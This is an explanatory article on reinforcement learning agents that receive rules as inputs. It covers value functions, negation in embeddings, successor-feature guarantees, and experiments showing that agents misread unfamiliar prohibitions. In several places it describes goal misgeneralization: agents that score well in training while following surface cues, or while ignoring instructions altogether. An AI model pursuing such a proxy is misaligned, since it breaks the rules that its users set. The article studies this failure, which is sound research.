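# Agents that learn surface patterns of their rule inputs instead of following the rules

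## What does it mean to give an agent a rule as an input?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score better later. Most such agents learn one task under one fixed set of rules. A *conditioned agent* instead has a network that takes a goal, an instruction or a rule as input along with its observations, so users can change the rule without retraining the network. One network may then work with many rules, including some that never came up in training. But the agent may have learned something that merely correlated with its training rules, in which case it can skillfully do the wrong thing under a new rule.

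Suppose the owner of a household robot that fetches, cleans and carries tells it not to enter the room with the blue door. A rule like this, which states what an agent must, may or must not do apart from the task it is pursuing, is a *norm*. The part of the input that carries the rule in force is the *norm channel*. Nothing physical keeps the robot out of the room. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents pick up the customs of a simulated community, includes this distinction in its definition of a norm, which sorts behavior into permissible and impermissible and is backed by sanctions, whereas a wall would block the way.

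### From a value function to one that takes a rule

A few terms from reinforcement learning come first. The *state* is the robot's situation as it perceives it: where it stands, which doors are in view, how full the battery is. An *action* is a move open to it in that state. The *reward* is the number it receives after acting, say +1 for delivering a cup. A *policy* is a mapping from states to actions, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. A *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come. The most useful version for choosing actions, as Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets it out, is

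Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in state s with action a.

E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the robot has an accurate Q for the best policy, it only has to pick the action with the highest value.

This Q works for only one goal, so a function that estimates progress toward the cup doesn't help in finding the charger. One could learn a separate function for each goal, but nothing learned about one goal would carry over to similar goals. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed a single function Q(s, a, g; θ), in which g is the goal and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. A goal in their sense changes only the reward, so walls and doors behave the same whatever the goal is. In the training set-up of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), every goal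 g has its own reward function r_g, each episode starts with a goal that stays fixed throughout, and the policy receives the state and goal together at every step.

How does the goal get into the network? The blunt way is to string state and goal together as one long input. Schaul and colleagues mostly used two separate streams. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), the other turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length, and a simple function h combines them:

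Q(s, a, g) = h(φ(s, a), ψ(g)).

These lists are *embeddings*. If h is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, then an action with embedding (0.9, 0.1) has value 0.9 under the goal (1, 0) and value 0.1 under the goal (0, 1). To train the two streams, the researchers first put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found a short list for each row and each column so that the products of these lists reproduced the table. They then trained one network to produce the row lists from states and the other to produce the column lists from goals. The second network will produce a list for any goal, including one that was not in the table.

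In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the possible goals and got useful behavior on the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained only on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. Policy quality there was 24%, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best possible behavior scores 100. The agent already knew the fourth room but had never had a goal there. These networks were tiny by present standards, so the exact figure matters less than the gap between new goals scattered among old ones and new goals in a region where training had set none. Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, extended the design to agents that choose among longer routines as well as single actions.

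Formally, replacing a goal g with a norm n is a small change. Li and colleagues define the reward as the task reward minus a penalty λ whenever an action breaks the norm in force. The function to learn becomes Q(s, a, n), a *conditioned value function*, and ψ(n) becomes the *norm embedding*. A shortcut through the blue door should have a low value when n is the owner's rule and its ordinary value when n is some other rule. Alcaraz uses this notation for functions that estimate future violations of a norm n, and evaluates them in six small hand-built cases, none of which tests a norm held out of training.

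Norms bring a difficulty that goals mostly lack, because similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that using a neural network for this job assumes, roughly, that a small change in the task description makes a small change in the values. That is reasonable for two charging points a meter apart. But a norm has an *operator* ("do not enter") and an *argument* ("the room with the blue door"), and changing two words in the operator reverses the required behavior. Very different wordings can also carry the same norm. Logicians who study obligation treat a prohibition on entering as equivalent to an obligation to stay out, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats the choice between the two forms as a matter of convenience.

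### Rule as reward, rule as input

The older way to make an agent respect a norm is to change its reward rather than its input. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds a second reward function that gives a fixed punishment exactly when an action violates the system of norms. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) took their second signal from a text classifier that had learned good and bad conduct from a children's comic strip, and used it to re-rank the agent's choices in small text adventures. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes a driving policy with rules from the UK Highway Code. The version that only imitated expert drivers followed the safe-speed rule on icy roads 43.6% of the time, partly because the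 experts sometimes broke it too. After the further training, the policy gave way correctly in every give-way condition tested.

Training a rule book into an agent's parameters can work very well for that one rule book, but changing the rules then takes more training. If the household robot learned its rule about the blue door this way, an owner who repaints the door or turns the room into a nursery has no way to tell the robot about the change.

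Designers want to supply the rule at run time mainly so that they can change it without retraining the agent. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for language models. Norms differ between cultures and regions and change over time, and some users have unusual needs. A game studio, for example, wants violent dialogue that a general-purpose assistant would refuse to write. Training a separate model for each group costs too much, and changing a "constitution", a list of principles that developers train into a model, also means training again. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model on many written safety policies, placing the policy in force in the instructions before the conversation. They found that the model also adapted to policies outside its training set.

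Giving an agent norms as input and training it on them through reward can produce similar behavior when the norms are fixed. The difference only matters when someone changes them. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a game between pedestrians and vehicles in which a language model given three social principles in its prompt performed comparably to a reinforcement learning agent given them as extra reward terms.

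Reward still shapes how an agent behaves when the rule is given as an input. A network learns to use its norm channel only insofar as its training rewards different behavior under different rules. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) use this point to argue against the idea that a written specification reaches a model by a separate, more authoritative route. They argue that scored behavior also shapes the mapping from rule text to action, and that it leaves open whether the agent treats the text as binding or as one more clue to what will be rewarded.

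### What a norm channel can carry

Ordinary text is the most familiar form, and the blue-door rule is already written in it. An owner can write rules in text, but the network has to connect the words to the doors they describe.

Writing a rule as a logical formula removes the ambiguity of wording. Many researchers use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formulas in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) have parts such as ¬(yellow ∨ blue) U green, meaning "touch neither yellow nor blue until you reach green". For the robot, ¬blue U charger would mean staying out of the blue room until it reaches the charger. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) convert such a formula into a sequence of simpler conditions and feed those to the policy. A precise formula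 does not guarantee that the network will interpret the rule correctly.

A cost limit is a single number. If every entry into the blue room adds one point to the robot's cost, the limit is the number of points the robot may accumulate, and a limit of zero forbids entry altogether. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares policies that take the limit as an input with ordinary methods that need retraining for each new limit. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also aims to avoid this retraining. The owner can use this input to set how much cost is allowed, but not to change what counts as a cost.

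A vector can express a wider range of rules. In Borsa and colleagues' experiments, four numbers set the reward for picking up each of four kinds of object, so (1, −1, 0, 0) means "collect the first kind and avoid the second". A vector for the robot might hold one number for each room, with a negative number for the blue room.

The policy document is at the other end, and may run to pages and include exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' sample policy for a game studio permits graphic fights, blood and dead bodies but excludes severed limbs. A household policy might keep the robot out of the blue room except when the smoke alarm sounds, and leave the robot to work out whether the exception applies.

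### Three robots

Suppose the robot trained in many simulated homes, with rules about doors of many colors, and the forbidden door happened to always be the last one along the corridor. Position is then a *surface correlate*, meaning a feature of the rule's form or setting that correlated with correct behavior in training but is not what the rule means. We can now compare three robots that are equally good at fetching cups.

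| Situation | Robot that honors the rule | Robot that ignores the rule | Robot that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training home, forbidden door last | Stays out of the forbidden room | Enters when the task leads there | Stays out of the forbidden room |
| New home, blue door first, rule forbids blue | Stays out of the first room | Enters when the task leads there | Enters the first room, avoids the last |
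| Same home, rule now forbids the door with the brass handle, in the middle | Stays out of the middle room | Enters when the task leads there | Enters the middle room, avoids the last |
| Same home, no rule in force | Enters any room the task requires | Enters any room the task requires | Still avoids the last room |

The robot that ignores the rule keeps collecting penalties, so the problem is visible during training, but the robot that follows the cue makes no mistakes until the doors move. The second robot's failure closely resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

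Going by the table, an agent *honors* a rule when it behaves as the rule's meaning requires, even when the rule is new or surface cues suggest different behavior. It is *pattern-matching* a rule when it chooses its behavior using surface features that correlate with the rule's meaning, so that the behavior fits the training rules but not the meaning of new ones. Both definitions describe behavior and leave open whether the network understands the rule, which a record of the doors a robot opened couldn't settle. A verdict applies only to the kinds of rules tested, since a robot might honor rules about colors and pattern-match rules about handles. Testers also have to check that the robot can do what the rule requires, because a robot that rolls through the wrong door on a faulty wheel has not misread the rule.

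### How close published tests come to norms

Most published tests of conditioned agents use instructions ("go to the green square") or constraints (a cost limit, a region to avoid). Few directly cover social or legal norms, though two benchmarks from 2026 come close.

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed three multimodal language models in 550 simulated household and public scenes. The models could reach each goal politely or rudely, and only the guidance varied within a scene. The models complied in 24.7% of trials when the guidance mentioned no norm and in 63.8% when it stated the specific rule. Compliance with the norm of avoiding private rooms, the closest to the blue door example, rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. Stating the rule clearly changes behavior. But these are familiar norms, and a reminder that named only the general category raised overall compliance to 43.9%, so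 part of the gain may come from prompting the models to apply manners they had already learned.

Li and colleagues avoid that problem with 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, such as a prescribed exit door or a zigzag queue. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it finished its task without violating it in 90.7% of episodes on a familiar floor plan and 88.7% on new ones. When it had to infer the norm from how others behaved and who was sanctioned, it succeeded in 44.0% of episodes on the familiar floor plan. On the 12 norms about where an agent may go, the model scored 100% on both kinds of floor plan when told the norm. A strong language model can apparently follow a plain, unfamiliar blue-door rule in a grid world. The benchmark does not test an agent whose own training tied such rules to a misleading cue. Its one training experiment holds out 17 of the 50 norms, but the agent has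 to infer the norm instead of receiving it as input.

A direct test would train an agent on some norms given as input, then test it on others, including cases where the surface cues and the norm's meaning call for different behavior. Until such tests are common, the evidence has to come largely from work on instructions and constraints. That evidence is relevant to norms because the training setup is the same. The network receives an encoded rule alongside its observation and is rewarded for behavior that fits the rule, so following any cue that always accompanied the rule would have earned the same reward. The analogy is weakest when a norm is not part of the task's goal. An instruction usually defines the agent's task, so it matters throughout the episode, whereas the blue-door rule makes no difference until the robot has a reason to go through the door. An agent therefore probably gets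 fewer chances to learn what a norm means than what its instructions mean, and its success with instructions may overstate how well it would do with norms.

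## Why can training reward an agent that has misread its rules?

The robot that avoids the last door earns full reward in its training homes, even though the reward correctly penalizes every entry into a forbidden room. Reward depends only on behavior in those homes, and several readings of a rule can lead to the same behavior there.

### Many functions fit the same training rules

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a measure of error, the *loss*, as small as possible. For a conditioned value function the loss is roughly

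L(θ) = average of [Q(s, a, n; θ) − Q*(s, a, n)]² over the training rules n and the situations met under them,

where Q* is the correct value function. (In practice the algorithm has to estimate Q* from rewards, so this is a generous version.) A held-out rule appears nowhere in that average. If two networks agree on the training rules, they have the same loss, however much they disagree about other rules.

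The number of ties grows quickly with the number of held-out rules. Suppose the robot faces one door and has to decide whether to go in under each of 20 held-out rules. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or about a million. All of them are compatible with zero training loss, but only one is right under every rule. More practice on the training rules won't break the tie. The argument also applies to a familiar rule in an unfamiliar setting, such as a home where the blue door comes first.

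Each training run still produces one particular function, and which one depends on the network's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the random starting values and the variety of the training data. Researchers have studied these influences by building training sets that two rules fit equally well.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In every training question, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct English rule. All the models scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. On sentences where the two rules differ, each stable run scored either 0% or 100%. The result depended on a side task in which the models copied sentences. None of 50 random starts learned the correct rule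 when no copied sentence had a clause interrupting the main clause, but most stable runs learned it when nearly all the copied sentences had one. With some mixtures, the rule a model learned depended on its random start.

In a similar experiment, architecture and optimizer settings affected which rule the networks applied to new strings. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The training labels fitted both "equal numbers of each" and "properly nested", and every network reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, networks with one layer never applied the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers applied either rule, depending on settings and random seed. A few judged the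 new strings only by their first symbol. They can't have done that on the training strings, because the shortcut gets half of the negative examples wrong. A cue can therefore govern behavior in new cases without visibly affecting behavior in familiar ones, so training performance may not reveal that a network relies on a surface correlate.

*Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues, 2022) compared two agent designs on simulated walking and running, using the same training data and losses for both. One took the task description as an ordinary input, and the other used it to generate the parameters of a separate policy network. The second design earned clearly more reward on unseen tasks. The tasks differed only in numbers such as desired speed and torso length, so the result shows that architecture affects the outcome, but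 not which architecture would help an agent interpret a norm correctly.

### Three readings of "not"

The following example simplifies an experiment in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019). An agent stands in a room with two objects. It has learned to obey commands such as "find a ball" for seven objects: a ball, a box, a cup, a hat, a lamp, a shoe and a kettle. It has also practiced commands such as "find something that is not a ball", but only with the first six names, and only in rooms where both objects came from those six. The agent now scores 100%, but we can't tell from that score what it has learned.

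The agent may have learned the true rule, that anything except the named object will do. Or it may have memorized a list of acceptable objects for each phrase, so that "not a ball" means "box, cup, hat, lamp or shoe". Or it may reverse the instruction only for the six names it has seen after "not", and ignore "not" in front of any other name.

| Trial | True rule | Memorized lists | "Not" ignored for unfamiliar names |
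|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "not a ball", with ball and cup | Cup | Cup | Cup |
| New: "not a ball", with ball and kettle | Kettle | Neither object is on the list, so it has to guess | Kettle |
| New: "not a kettle", with kettle and ball | Ball | No list exists for this phrase, so it has to guess | Kettle |

If the tester uses only new names after "not", as in the last row, an agent that follows the true rule scores 100%, one that keeps lists scores about 50%, and one that ignores "not" scores 0%. The middle row also matters because the agent that ignores "not" answers correctly there, and only the agent that keeps lists has trouble.

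Hill and colleagues suspected that their agents, which did worse than chance on new names after practicing with six, had memorized lists. But agents that relied on memorized lists and guessed randomly on new names would score at chance, so the name itself probably also drew the agents toward the named object. Training had rewarded them for going to that object whenever "not" was absent.

A large enough vocabulary may make it easier for a network to learn the general rule than to store the exceptions. Lists for six names need 6 × 5 = 30 entries, and lists for 100 names need 9,900. But an agent that stored all 9,900 entries would still score 100% in training, and so would one that ignored "not" before a 101st name that never appeared in training.

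A robot that has learned "do not enter" for six rooms may have read the rule in any of the same three ways. It may stay out of whatever room the rule names. It may have memorized which rooms are allowed under each of the six prohibitions. Or, when told not to enter a seventh room, it may go in because the rule mentions that room.

### Similar wording, opposite values

A little arithmetic shows what a network is up against when similar wordings have opposite meanings. Suppose the norm embeddings of "enter the blue room" and "do not enter the blue room" are only 0.1 apart, and that the action of going through the blue door should have value +1 under the instruction and −1 under the prohibition. The value has to fall by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so the function must change at a rate of at least

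|+1 − (−1)| / 0.1 = 20 per unit of distance

somewhere between the two points. "Stay out of the blue room" might lie 0.3 from "do not enter the blue room", and between those two the value should not change at all. The network needs a function that is very steep in one direction and flat in another.

Suppose training never forbade entering the green room, and the network has correctly learned the value +1 for going in under "enter the green room". Suppose also that the prohibition is again 0.1 away from that instruction, and that the function changes by at most 5 per unit of distance in this region. The value of going in under the prohibition is then at least 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot goes in if staying outside is worth 0.

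In the two-stream design, the value is the dot product φ(s, a) · ψ(n), so the two values can differ by at most the length of φ(s, a) times 0.1, the distance between the two rules' vectors. For opposite values that differ by 2, φ(s, a) needs a length of at least 20. If a designer scales all the vectors to length 1, the values can differ by at most 0.1, and the agent can't produce opposite values unless training moves the two rules' vectors apart.

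Researchers usually measure how close such sentences are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence about research grants left the similarity at 0.98, whereas inserting a harmless "very well" lowered it to 0.96. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so the negated sentence is 0.2 away from the original, which would require a rate of 10 instead of 20. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared nine embedding models on a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity. Eight placed the headline closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. The pattern was weaker across a large set of sentence pairs. Where human raters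 had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. Embeddings do reflect negation, but often less strongly than they reflect topic.

Models that match pictures to captions work much like the two-stream value function, with a picture in place of the state and action. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, ranked pictures almost identically for "a" and "no" followed by the same object (a rank correlation of 0.94). When the caption said "no" before the object, CLIP scored a picture without the object above a picture with it only 11.2% of the time. The best version fine-tuned by other researchers reached 19.0%. The word "no" shifted the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the object's name outweighed the shift. Computing 1 − p outside the network,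 where p is CLIP's evidence that the object was present, raised the figure to 88.7%.

A conditioned agent has an advantage over CLIP because reward can push the embeddings of "enter the blue room" and "do not enter the blue room" far apart if both are training rules. If no training rule mentions the green room, the agent depends on "do not" shifting the embedding in the same way for that room, and by enough to separate the two rules.

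Transformers also seem to be generally biased against learning sharp reversals. The *sensitivity* of a function measures how readily its output changes when one input symbol changes. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers trained to zero error learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network, did on the same data. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a reason: a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to its parameters raise the loss sharply. This bias is only a tendency. A theory in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn a function that depends on the first symbol alone, but they learned it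 in experiments with inputs of practical length. One decisive "not" in a short rule may be no harder to learn.

### How far substitution can take a learner

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of what an agent can work out from its training examples, starting from a simple kind of inference. Suppose a robot has seen "do not enter the blue room" and "stay out of the blue room" in the same homes, and the correct action was the same for both in each home. If it has seen only the first phrase in another home, it can treat the second as equivalent and predict the correct action there too.

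Chang and colleagues call two fragments a and a′ *functionally k-equivalent* if the training data contain at least k contexts c in which both occur, and f(a, c) = f(a′, c) in every such context. The *k-coverage* of the data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training input by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. They define pattern matching as generalization within that coverage. Unlike the habit of avoiding the last door, pattern matching in this sense can be entirely successful, because the data support the equivalence behind each swap.

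To see whether coverage predicts what networks do, they used tasks with two steps:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

For a norm, x₁ might be the operator and x₂ the argument. Together they determine which room is off limits, and x₃, the scene, then determines the action. The researchers generated f₁ and f₂ at random, so that a network could not exploit any other regularity, and trained transformers on them from scratch. Accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of shared contexts supporting the swaps. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long training continued.

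"Not a kettle" in the example above falls outside coverage because the phrase occurs in no training context, so no swap leads to it. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that no finite set of examples lets a pure pattern-matcher conclude that "not" reverses every statement.

Their theory also gives the amount of data needed. With n possible symbols, a learner that relies on coverage needs about nᶜ random training examples to handle every new combination of familiar steps, where

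c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2.0 if one shared context is enough evidence and 2.25 if the learner needs two, and it approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more. GPT-2-style transformers with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters had measured exponents between 2.13 and 2.28, and larger networks did not lower the exponent. At 2.26, the main model's exponent, going from 50 symbols to 200 takes about 23 times as much data. A designer who doubles the number of operators and rooms in a rule language should therefore expect to need far more than double the training examples, at least if the agent can rely only on substitution.

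Some rules are hard to learn even when data are plentiful. One example is "stay out of the blue room while the battery is above 20%". The room is equally forbidden at 90% and at 30%, but at 30% the robot should perhaps be heading for the charger. The battery level affects the right action both through the rule and directly, so the robot can't treat the two levels as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity*. In their version of the problem, a network still made errors after training on 50,000 of roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Extremely long training raised its accuracy to 96%, but the network had formed separate internal representations for different values of the ambiguous input when a single one, such as "room forbidden", would have been enough. Training networks to write out the intermediate result first reduced the data they needed but did not remove the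 ambiguity.

The theory covers fixed-length strings of symbols with one correct answer each, not agents that act over many steps, and it deliberately leaves out other ways to generalize. Real rules have structure that random functions lack. "Do not enter" makes the same contribution before "blue room" as before "green room", and a network that applies one operation to both could generalize beyond coverage. Chang and colleagues list this kind of reuse as a separate mechanism, along with the use of general properties, such as the order of two inputs making no difference. The boundary still helps in interpreting a test, because an agent that reliably handles rules outside coverage must be using something more than substitution. If an agent uses only substitution, the theory gives no way to predict which mistake it will make.

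### A case with a guarantee

For one class of tasks, mathematicians can limit how badly an agent will do under a goal it has never trained on. The method comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of known events:

r(s, a, s′) = e(s, a, s′) · w.

Here s′ is the next state, e lists the events that occur in the step, and w lists what each event is worth. For the household robot, e might record cups delivered and entries into the blue room.

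For each policy π it has learned, the agent estimates how much of each event to expect from now on, with later events counting for less. These totals are the policy's *successor features*, F(s, a). The policy's value under any weights w is F(s, a) · w. Suppose the robot knows a shortcut through the blue room, with totals (0.9, 1), and a detour with totals (0.7, 0). If entering the room carries no penalty, w = (1, 0), and the shortcut is worth 0.9 against 0.7 for the detour. When the owner forbids the room, w becomes (1, −1). The shortcut is now worth −0.1 and the detour is still worth 0.7, so the robot takes the detour without further training.

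*Generalized policy improvement* applies this comparison in every state. The agent evaluates all its old policies under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value that any of them offers. Barreto and colleagues proved that the loss compared with the best possible policy satisfies

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × (e_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

The symbol e_max is the greatest length of the event list, min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights to those of the nearest training task, and ε is the largest error in the agent's value estimates. If γ = 0.9, e_max = 1 and ε = 0, the agent loses at most 2 when the nearest training task is 0.1 away. This limit is meaningful because total reward lies between −10 and 10 when the weights have length 1. But if the new task reverses the nearest training task's weights, the distance is 2 and the bound is 40, which is uninformative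 because no policy could lose more than 20. The agent may still do well, as the robot with a detour among its policies did, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

This guarantee works because tasks with nearby weights always have nearby rewards, whereas nearby sentences can specify very different rewards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the theory that doesn't require a weighted sum and measures the distance between tasks by the largest difference in their rewards. This measure correctly places "enter" and "do not enter" far apart.

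Borsa and colleagues extended the method to a network that also predicts successor features for policies it has never trained. Querying the network at the new task itself reduces the distance to zero, but the approximation error for that task remains. Because training does not measure this error, the underdetermination problem returns. Their agents did handle negative weights fairly well after training only on positive ones, though they received the weights directly.

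These guarantees also assume that the new task has the same dynamics as the training tasks, meaning that actions have the same effects. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Robust Successor Features* by adding a term that grows as the dynamics diverge from those in training. In a grid world, their agent chose the right action in 93.6% of cases with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for the design of Borsa and colleagues. Their theory still requires both rewards and dynamics to be weighted sums of known features.

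Many norms don't fit these assumptions. An owner supplies a sentence, which a network has to turn into weights. If the network reads "do not enter the blue room" as a positive weight on blue-room entries, generalized policy improvement will optimize for the wrong goal. The list of events must also already include whatever the norm is about. If e doesn't record which door has a brass handle, no choice of weights can forbid using that door. Exceptions need their own entries, such as "entered the blue room while the smoke alarm was silent", and ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. A rule like "no more than twice a day" depends on what happened earlier, so the state has to include a count.

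Even when a norm fits, the theorem limits lost reward, not the number of violations. If each forbidden entry carries a penalty of 1, a limit of 2 on lost reward still allows two entries in quick succession. An owner who wants the robot to stay out altogether needs a stricter guarantee.

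## What does an agent do with a prohibition it has never been given?

No theorem like the one for weighted events covers rules written as sentences, so researchers have had to test how agents respond to them. The obvious test is to teach an agent the names of many objects, train it to avoid some of them on command, and then tell it to avoid one of the others. Two groups ran versions of this test around 2020. They used toy environments and networks that were tiny by present standards, but later studies have rarely isolated the question as well.

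### Six words after "not"

The "not a ball" example is a simplified version of an experiment that Hill and colleagues ran in a simulated 3D room. To "find" an object, the agent had to come within two meters of it and keep looking at it for five time steps, which took about 20 decisions. The test used eight object names that the agent knew but had never seen after "not", including "teddy", "cushion" and "tennis ball".

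| Names practiced after "not" | Accuracy on practiced names | Accuracy on the eight new names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the agent that scored 40% with six names went to the prohibited object more often than to the other one. An agent that goes to the named object in a fraction s of trials and guesses in the rest has an accuracy of (1 − s)/2, so 40% corresponds to s = 0.2. Similarly, an agent would score 78% by applying "not" correctly in 56% of trials and guessing in the other 44%. Real agents may not divide their trials this neatly, but even the best of these three got more than one in five new prohibitions wrong.

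Training accuracy showed the opposite pattern. A designer who picked an agent by its training score would have picked the one with six names, which was perfect in training but scored below chance afterwards. This is what one would expect if the agent had memorized lists, as Hill and colleagues suspected.

The three figures come without any measure of how much results varied between training runs, so the gap between 40% and 50% might partly be chance. The kinds of objects also changed along with the number of names, since the list of 100 shares only nine objects with the list of 40 and is mostly furniture and appliances. Still, the rise from 40% to 78% is large, and more variety is the most likely cause.

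The same kind of agent learned to find every object and to lift about 30 of them, and it then lifted 12 others on command with near-perfect accuracy. Those 30 or so examples were enough for "lift" even though 40 were too few for "not", so unfamiliar combinations of words can't be the whole problem. One likely difference is that "lift a helicopter" still sends the agent to the helicopter, as "find a helicopter" did, whereas "not a helicopter" requires it to go elsewhere after it has learned to approach whatever object is named.

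Agents can also fail at positive commands when their practice is narrow enough. After practicing "put" with only three objects, agents put new objects on a bed with 63% accuracy in the 3D room and 40% in a flat grid seen from above. Centering the grid view on the agent raised accuracy there to 60%. Hill and colleagues concluded that an agent's viewpoint affects how well it generalizes, though they did not test whether centering the view helps with negation.

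### High reward without reading the instruction

*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) asked whether six examples of each operator could be enough, instead of 100. The agents moved around grids that held between two and eight objects. In one world, modeled on the game Minecraft, the top row of the image showed a picture of an object, followed by "~" if the agent had to get something else. The agent gained 1 point for a right object, lost 1 point for a wrong one, and received a small penalty for every step. The researchers split the objects into a training set, a validation set for deciding which version of the agent to keep, and a test set. The agents in the Minecraft-like world had never seen the test objects. In the other world, called MiniGrid, the instructions were text and the agents had already learned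 to fetch the test objects, which is closer to Hill and colleagues' design.

Reward was a poor measure of whether an agent followed its instructions. An episode ended when the agent reached a rewarded object or ran out of time, so an agent that rushed from object to object would soon reach the right one. Without using the instruction, it would far outscore an agent that moved at random.

To detect this, León and colleagues built maps with two objects, one rewarded and one penalized, and tested each agent with *reliable* instructions, which pointed to the rewarded object, and *deceptive* ones, which pointed to the penalized object. An agent that follows instructions should do well with the first kind and badly with the second, while an agent that ignores them should score the same with both. The table gives the results in the Minecraft-like world as multiples of a random walker's score. The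 Atari network and the ResNet are standard image-processing designs, and the researchers built the third network to fit the grid.

| Network and number of training objects | Ordinary maps, new objects | New negated instruction, reliable | New negated instruction, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 6 | 2.87 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| ResNet, 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| Grid-matched, 6 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
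| Atari, 20 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| ResNet, 20 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Grid-matched, 20 | 3.81 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

With six training objects, the Atari network earned the highest reward on ordinary maps with new objects, but it earned about the same reward whether the instruction was true or false. Negation was not the difficulty, because the network scored 3.89 and 3.92 with positive instructions. The grid-matched network was the only one of the three that followed its instructions, but it earned the lowest reward on ordinary maps, so ranking the networks by reward would have put them in the wrong order.

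On longer instructions that chained several tasks together, the Atari network trained on 20 objects needed about 21 steps per instruction, fewer than any other network, but collected 2.99 times the random walker's reward. The grid-matched network took 33 steps and collected 7.45 times the random walker's reward. Someone watching both might well have thought the Atari network was more capable because it was faster.

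Fitting the grid matters because it gives each object, including the one pictured in the instruction, its own place in the early layers' output. These layers scan the image through a small window that moves in fixed jumps. In the grid-matched network, the window and the jumps divide the tiles evenly, and the output has one cell for each tile. When a window straddles two tiles, it blends them, and later layers have to separate them. A grid-matched network whose early layers kept their random starting values still made some use of negated instructions after 20 objects (2.25 reliable, 0.94 deceptive), so the layout itself must contribute to this ability.

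The fit between network and tiles doesn't explain everything. In MiniGrid, the Atari network's window suits the tiles and the instructions arrive separately, and the network followed new negated instructions after only six objects (2.83 against 0.44). The ResNet, which does not fit the tiles, ignored "not" after six objects (3.02 against 2.97) but followed it after 20 (5.05 against 0.20). More variety made up for the poor fit, much as it had helped in the 3D room. This is useful for a household robot, because its camera image has no tiles to match.

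León and colleagues put the negation sign after the object ("copper ~" rather than "~ copper") because agents that saw the sign first tended to learn only the positive tasks initially, and sometimes did not progress beyond them.

### Stopping before the rule becomes a list

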